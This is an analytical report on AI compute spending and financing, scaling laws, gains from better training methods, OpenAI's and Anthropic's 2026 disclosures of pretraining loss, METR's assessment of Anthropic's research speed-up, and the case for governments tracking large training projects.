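Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September 2026, including a credit line, according to Nolan. That is about a sixth of its commitments. Its business brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months, before capital spending. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. Even with all this money, future revenue will have to cover most of these commitments.

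Anthropic avoids much of the up-front expense of chips and data centres by renting them. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, about a twentieth of what it spent on compute and infrastructure. The owners increasingly borrow to buy the chips and build the data centres.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic project, which the company announced in November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. The larger part, $34.5 billion, is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. The arrangement works in four steps:

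1. Investors, led by funds that the firm Apollo manages, lend money to a company created for this one deal.
2. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

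Broadcom has a reason to take this risk, because it earns money when more TPUs go into use. Its promise also makes the loans cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with Broadcom's backing and asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. The guarantee accounts for only part of the difference, because investors in the unprotected part are also repaid last.

Five project companies borrowed the remaining $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They rent the space to Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

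Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. There is good evidence for this in the near term. Lenders and suppliers arranged much of the financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and some lenders accepted risk without a guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone hope to use the same financing model for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

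But the guarantees concentrate risk in a few suppliers. Google and Amazon already own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing, buy its models and compete with it. They are also stretching their own finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

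## Does more spending make models more capable?

Lenders and chipmakers finance data centres because they expect more computing to keep producing better models. That expectation goes back to experiments in which researchers trained many small language models and found that errors fell in a regular way as the models and the amount of text grew. The experiments are good evidence that more compute improves a model's predictions of text. Better predictions are less closely tied to particular abilities, and nobody has run similar experiments on how a company's whole budget affects its models' abilities.

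### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89, and this pattern held as compute grew more than a millionfold. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

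Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Kaplan's team recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models. With ten times the budget, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found instead that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training, whatever the length of the run, which made short runs look worse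 than they needed to.

Hoffmann's team tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven points above Gopher.

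### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants that best matched the team's training runs were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

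For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. For Gopher, they are 0.052 and 0.251, which gives a loss of 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.03, but having less training text raised it by 0.09.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The table starts with Chinchilla and multiplies the compute by ten twice, dividing the increase equally between parameters and text. The costs are based on the earlier example's price of $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOP.

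| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.94 | $0.8 million |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.86 | $8 million |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.81 | $82 million |

Spending more on training brings predictable but quickly diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in spending cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.072 for an extra $7 million, and the second lowers it by only 0.051 for an extra $74 million.

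The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and repeated the calculation. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which imply that ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, more than the original constants implied. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the team's lead authors later confirmed, and the paper had rounded the results too heavily. The correction has a larger effect on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. For a model like Chinchilla, the original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used.

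Developers now often exceed that ratio on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. Part of a training budget can therefore go towards making a model cheaper to run instead of lowering its loss. The exponents in scaling laws also vary between experimental set-ups, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these laws as local descriptions of data, not universal theorems.

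### Why loss doesn't predict particular abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text involves skills such as finding flaws in software, so a large improvement in a rare skill may barely change the average. Many useful tasks also require a long series of correct steps, and steady improvement in the steps can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 60% of the time.

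*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. Some of this irregularity comes from the measurements. In one set of experiments, results on a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend because the models were too similar, but a trend appeared when the range of models was wider. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability when the training data stays the same. That helps a developer compare its own models, but outsiders rarely know what data a company used.

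Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, illustrates the problem. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic had not specifically trained it for this, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

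A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview*, repeats Anthropic's comparison of the model with its previous one, Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement was small on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where the score rose from 91.3% to 94.6%. It was much larger in a test of writing working attacks on the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

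The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and knew it was rising fast. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still well above AISI's trend line, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Both models succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks in the test, so AISI could not measure their upper limit.

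### Putting models on one scale

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to separate the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale covering 179 models. They assumed that:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The team searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. The resulting scale can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

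The calculation uses neither release dates nor compute, so it does not assume that bigger models are better. Capability still rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues looked within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes. Within a generation, ten times the compute added an estimated 0.28 to 0.46 units, or 0.39 on average.

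The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. In Epoch AI's data, training compute grew fivefold a year, which would add about 0.27 units at the average Llama slope. Compute would then account for roughly half of the progress, and better methods and other changes for the rest. Compute's share would be a third at the lowest Llama slope and three-fifths at the highest. These shares depend on only twelve models, all well below today's frontier.

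A single number also can't show how models differ across tasks. Several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involved images. The available benchmarks emphasize mathematics and reasoning, so a high score may be a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with larger numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a speed-up plausibly between 1.3 and 3.1 times. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

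Reasoning models probably explain part of the acceleration, but OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the change and just outside that estimate's 90% interval. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in their own data, although their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. A sudden increase in the size of training runs is not an obvious explanation, because Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate.

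### Buying capability in other ways

Developers can also use compute to make models more capable through reinforcement learning. For o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about a tenth as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. For Grok 4, it estimates that reinforcement learning used between a tenth as much compute as pretraining and an equal amount.

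DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so the two models allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The research group METR estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1. The additional training, including the preliminary reasoning model, took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3. The estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap, and the 5% excludes preparatory experiments, but a small amount of reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model substantially.

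People can also buy capability after training, by letting a model do more work on each task. A model can use the extra tokens to explore, check its results and fix mistakes in one long attempt, or to make several separate attempts. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with the security company Irregular in which recent models made good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other subjects:

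| Test | Change in token limit per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | 10 million to 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved only at the higher limit |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance up by about 22% |
| Length of hacking task completed 80% of the time | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |
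| HealthBench, a healthcare test | Above the usual amount | No further gain |

The higher limits are affordable for a single task. A hacking attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But the number of tokens needed rises steeply with the length of the task. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

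These results are strong evidence of causation because AISI gave the same model different limits and observed what changed. They apply mainly to tasks where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack.

Token limits also complicate comparisons between models. Newer models gain more from a high limit, so the limit affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability across a range of token limits and using the same limits when comparing generations of models. Otherwise, a higher score may reflect a better model, a higher limit or both.

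### Does compute cause the improvement?

Compute and capability clearly rise together across released models. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combined METR's measurements with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that models with ten times the compute could handle tasks about five times as long. But it could not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, and release date predicted task length better than compute did. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B used about as much compute as the older GPT-3.5 but could handle much longer tasks.

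Rich developers can afford more chips, but they can also hire better researchers and buy better data. Spending, methods and data have all improved over time, so a chart of any one of them against capability would slope upwards. A company with a good model also earns revenue and attracts investors, which allows it to spend more. Some of the apparent gain may come from preparation for the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on test-like tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is and distort comparisons over time.

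*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate these influences using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The analysis adjusts for each model's developer and release period, which removes much of the advantage of belonging to a rich company. Ten times the compute still raised a typical score from 50% to about 69%. Among the larger models from major developers, the gain was smaller, from 50% to about 61%.

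Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all the models, but 80–90% at the frontier. The frontier figure comes from comparing the best models at the start and end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5's training compute, the team used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which looks too high. Even Epoch AI's upper figures for the run give only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the chip speed and utilisation in the earlier worked example. With that lower number, compute would still account for about nine-tenths of the improvement between the two models under the team's formula. The main finding also held when the team removed all the models whose compute estimates came from the same source.

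This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it does not come from an experiment. A company may give its largest model its best data and most experienced staff, and their effects would then be attributed to compute. The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the team had no data on how much compute those models used while answering. More compute does not guarantee that any one model will be more capable. After accounting for compute, developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

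Grok 4 and GPT-5, both released in the summer of 2025, are an exception to the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 7 × 10²⁵, a seventh as much, but GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index and Grok 4 scored 147. The compute estimates are uncertain, but an official who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

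The evidence is weakest for total spending, because few companies publish their research budgets. OpenAI's score on the index rose from 137 for GPT-4.5 to 150 for GPT-5, while its research spending grew and its final training run shrank. The extra money may have paid for the experiments that made GPT-5 better, but two models from one company are too few to separate that effect from better ideas, more reinforcement learning or more compute used for each answer.

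## How much of the progress comes from better methods?

GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Better data and training techniques can make up for a smaller training run. Researchers call such improvements algorithmic progress and measure them by how much compute they save.

### Measuring efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If last year's methods needed 10²⁶ FLOP to produce a certain model and this year's need 2 × 10²⁵, efficiency has risen fivefold. A developer can also keep its compute the same and get a better model. Researchers therefore talk about effective compute:

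effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A developer that doubles its compute and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute. Its new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on six times the original compute.

Developers can measure their own gains from better methods fairly directly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how they probably do it and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. From how performance rose with compute under its 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain from better methods is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

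Outsiders don't have the company's performance curves, so they start from a list of released models and need to know each one's training compute, capability and release date. Some analysts pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the minimum compute fell. Others fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date across all the models.

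Neither approach is very reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that the first has produced estimates of 30,000-fold a year and even higher, by fitting trend lines to a handful of models. The second often relies on the false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made one published growth rate as much as nine times the true one.

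### How fast efficiency is rising

Ho and colleagues put the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year. Their results for Meta's Llama models allow a rough check. Those models gained an average of 0.39 units of capability for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the frontier's yearly improvement of 0.55 units would have taken about 26 times as much compute if methods had not changed. Training compute actually grew about fivefold, so better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about five.

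The check also shows how uncertain the estimate is. The lowest Llama figure, 0.28 units, implies a yearly gain of about 18, and the highest, 0.46, implies about 3.

A higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes reinforcement learning and other later training, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A reader replying to the LessWrong version objected that the result relied on models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader agreed that others could soon match such models with much less compute, but wanted a separate figure for catching up with efficient developers.

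Epoch AI found published estimates of the gain from better methods ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess, which counts all stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Epoch AI acknowledges that this estimate is imprecise, but a simpler comparison gives a result within the same range. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, the exam-style test, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

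### Gains that appear only at scale

Some methods save a larger share of compute in large models than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the curves continue to 10²³ FLOP, a run 100,000 times larger, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer is more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from the transformer itself and from the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann's team found with Chinchilla. The experiments did not test gains from better data or later training.

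If the pattern holds, a company that keeps building larger models will measure rising efficiency even when its researchers have invented nothing new. The measured rate also depends on which older design an analyst compares against. Gundlach and colleagues note that progress can look exponential against one design and be zero against another. They also conclude that better methods have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with less.

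Davidson thinks the distortion is small for a company that measures its progress every year. In the invented example, the company could test its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain is a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.3.

Better data seems to matter more than better training recipes, at least in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data had made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they had made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

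| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes, pretraining at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Network design and training methods, projected to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Released models on many benchmarks | About 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 16- to 60-fold |

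The two lowest figures come from controlled experiments, but those experiments used small models and left out reinforcement learning. The higher figures include more of what developers do in practice, but they depend on guesses about compute. Some of the gap may also come from training on the output of existing models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The second developer does save that compute, but only after someone has trained the first model.

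### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Developers know far more about their own methods than outsiders do, and in late 2026 two of them published part of what they knew. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that developers use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance.

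The record covers 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. By November 2026, it had fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

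Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss. The researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of that curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

Anthropic responded on December 4. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of Claude models going back to the first one. The article also gave scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reported the figures:

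| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
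| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023, at 0.313, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview in April 2026, at 0.250, and the internal model in November. The comparison makes progress in 2026 look slightly faster than it was, because the internal model is the only one of these models that was not released.

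Only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict text better.

Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier, and all of them used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also predicted that a developer that set no limit on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

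This seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80–90% of the improvement at the frontier to compute. But their comparison left out reasoning models and ended in early 2025 with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. Anthropic's biggest gains came later. Part of the disagreement also comes from how analysts assign credit when a method works well only at large scale, since the gain then requires both the method and the compute.

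### What the disclosures leave out

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, which suggests that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored about ten points higher.

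Both companies plotted loss against date rather than compute. Loss could have fallen because of a larger run, better data or a better design, and an outsider can't calculate efficiency without knowing how much compute each model used. McCandlish's statement narrows the possibilities, but it gives only an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and only for "most" models.

The statement also covers only single training runs, not the experiments and synthetic data behind them, so it doesn't show that building a frontier model has become cheap. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, since it has asked lawmakers to lower the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in existing rules and the disclosure supports its case, but that is no reason to think the numbers are wrong.

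### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a developer's research came a month earlier, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI doing part of the research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

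METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main evidence was the AECI score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

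When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its judgement.

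The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. If reasoning training caused the first speed-up, it may also have caused the second. Each company sped up once, whereas a new boost from AI research assistants might have appeared as a second speed-up on top of the first.

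This fits the public scores well and is consistent with METR's uncertainty about late 2025. But METR also examined how Anthropic's staff were using AI, which benchmark scores can't show. There is stronger evidence that Anthropic sped up than that AI was the main reason.

### Why money still matters

Anthropic's spending on compute rose nearly fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though better methods save so much compute. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it.

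Methods whose benefits depend on scale are especially expensive to test. Davidson imagines a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A team that could afford only the smaller test might reasonably decide the idea wasn't worth pursuing, while a richer team could test it at the larger scale and find the bigger gain.

AI research assistants also run on chips, so compute can now do some of the work that only staff used to do. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guesses that AI tools made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, and researchers still have to wait for compute to run their experiments. METR's figures imply a much larger effect at Anthropic by October 2026.

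Data costs money too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Once a capability exists, the compute needed to reproduce it falls quickly. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $17 million to match in a year and under $3 million in two. The result depends heavily on the rate:

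| Yearly gain | Cost today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 6-fold | $100 million | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 10-fold | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 50-fold | $100 million | $2 million | $40,000 |

Cheaper chips would lower these costs further. If a dollar also bought 49% more performance each year, as Epoch AI estimates for chip purchases, the cost in the sixfold case would fall to about $11 million after one year and $1.3 million after two.

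These costs cover only the final run, and they assume that the latecomer knows the new methods. Leading developers keep many of their methods secret. Methods that work best at large scale will also save less in a small run. But a latecomer knows that the capability is achievable, can skip many failed experiments, and may be able to train on the output of a model that already has it.

DeepSeek released V3 about six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek says is comparable, and V3's final training run cost perhaps a tenth to a quarter as much. That is a bigger drop than a sixfold yearly decline would produce in six months, although the comparison covers only two models and uses costs instead of FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 also seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months.

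V3 and R1 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's permission. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones, and further behind the leading companies' internal models. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had an internal model whose pretraining loss nearly matched that of Fable 5.2, which it released later.

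Rivals with closed models can be close behind too. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that is four or five months of progress.

The biggest spender keeps its advantage even when training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but also lets those with the most compute go further. Suppose one developer can spend $1 billion on a run and another can spend $100 million. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the smaller developer can train a model that would have cost $600 million a year earlier. The larger one can train a model that would have cost $6 billion, so it still has ten times the effective compute.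 If the new methods work better at large scale, its lead grows.

High spending is therefore a good sign of who will reach a new capability first, but not of who can reach it later. Once a capability costs $3 million to reproduce, a list of companies with billion-dollar compute budgets will leave out most of those able to build it.

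## Why might high spending justify government awareness?

If the biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous capability first, a government that knows what they are training has some warning before the capability spreads. The case for government awareness rests on five premises:

1. The most capable AI models can cause serious harm to the public.
2. New capabilities appear first at the companies that spend the most on compute.
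3. Projects on that scale are few and hard to hide.
4. Companies commit the money before they have the capability, so early notice gives a government time to prepare.
5. Reporting a project costs very little compared with the project itself.

If all five premises hold, governments should know which of these projects are under way. This conclusion also depends on the value judgement that governments ought to take cheap precautions against serious harm, which few people would reject. Concluding that a government should also be able to stop a project would require further premises, such as that officials can tell which projects are too dangerous.

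### How the idea developed

Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but in 2021 they had nothing comparable for AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) complained that officials relied on convening experts when a question came up, and that this was too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI progress continuously, using research papers, benchmark results and tests of products already on sale. They also recommended tracking compute, data and funding, because a rise in these inputs can give earlier warning than a rise in test scores.

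The proposal required little of companies because it relied mainly on information that any customer or reader could get. Whittlestone and Clark said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Officials would therefore have learned little about an unannounced training run. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, new products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, ill-informed laws. Something like this happened in the European Union, where early drafts of the AI Act did not deal with general-purpose models, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*.

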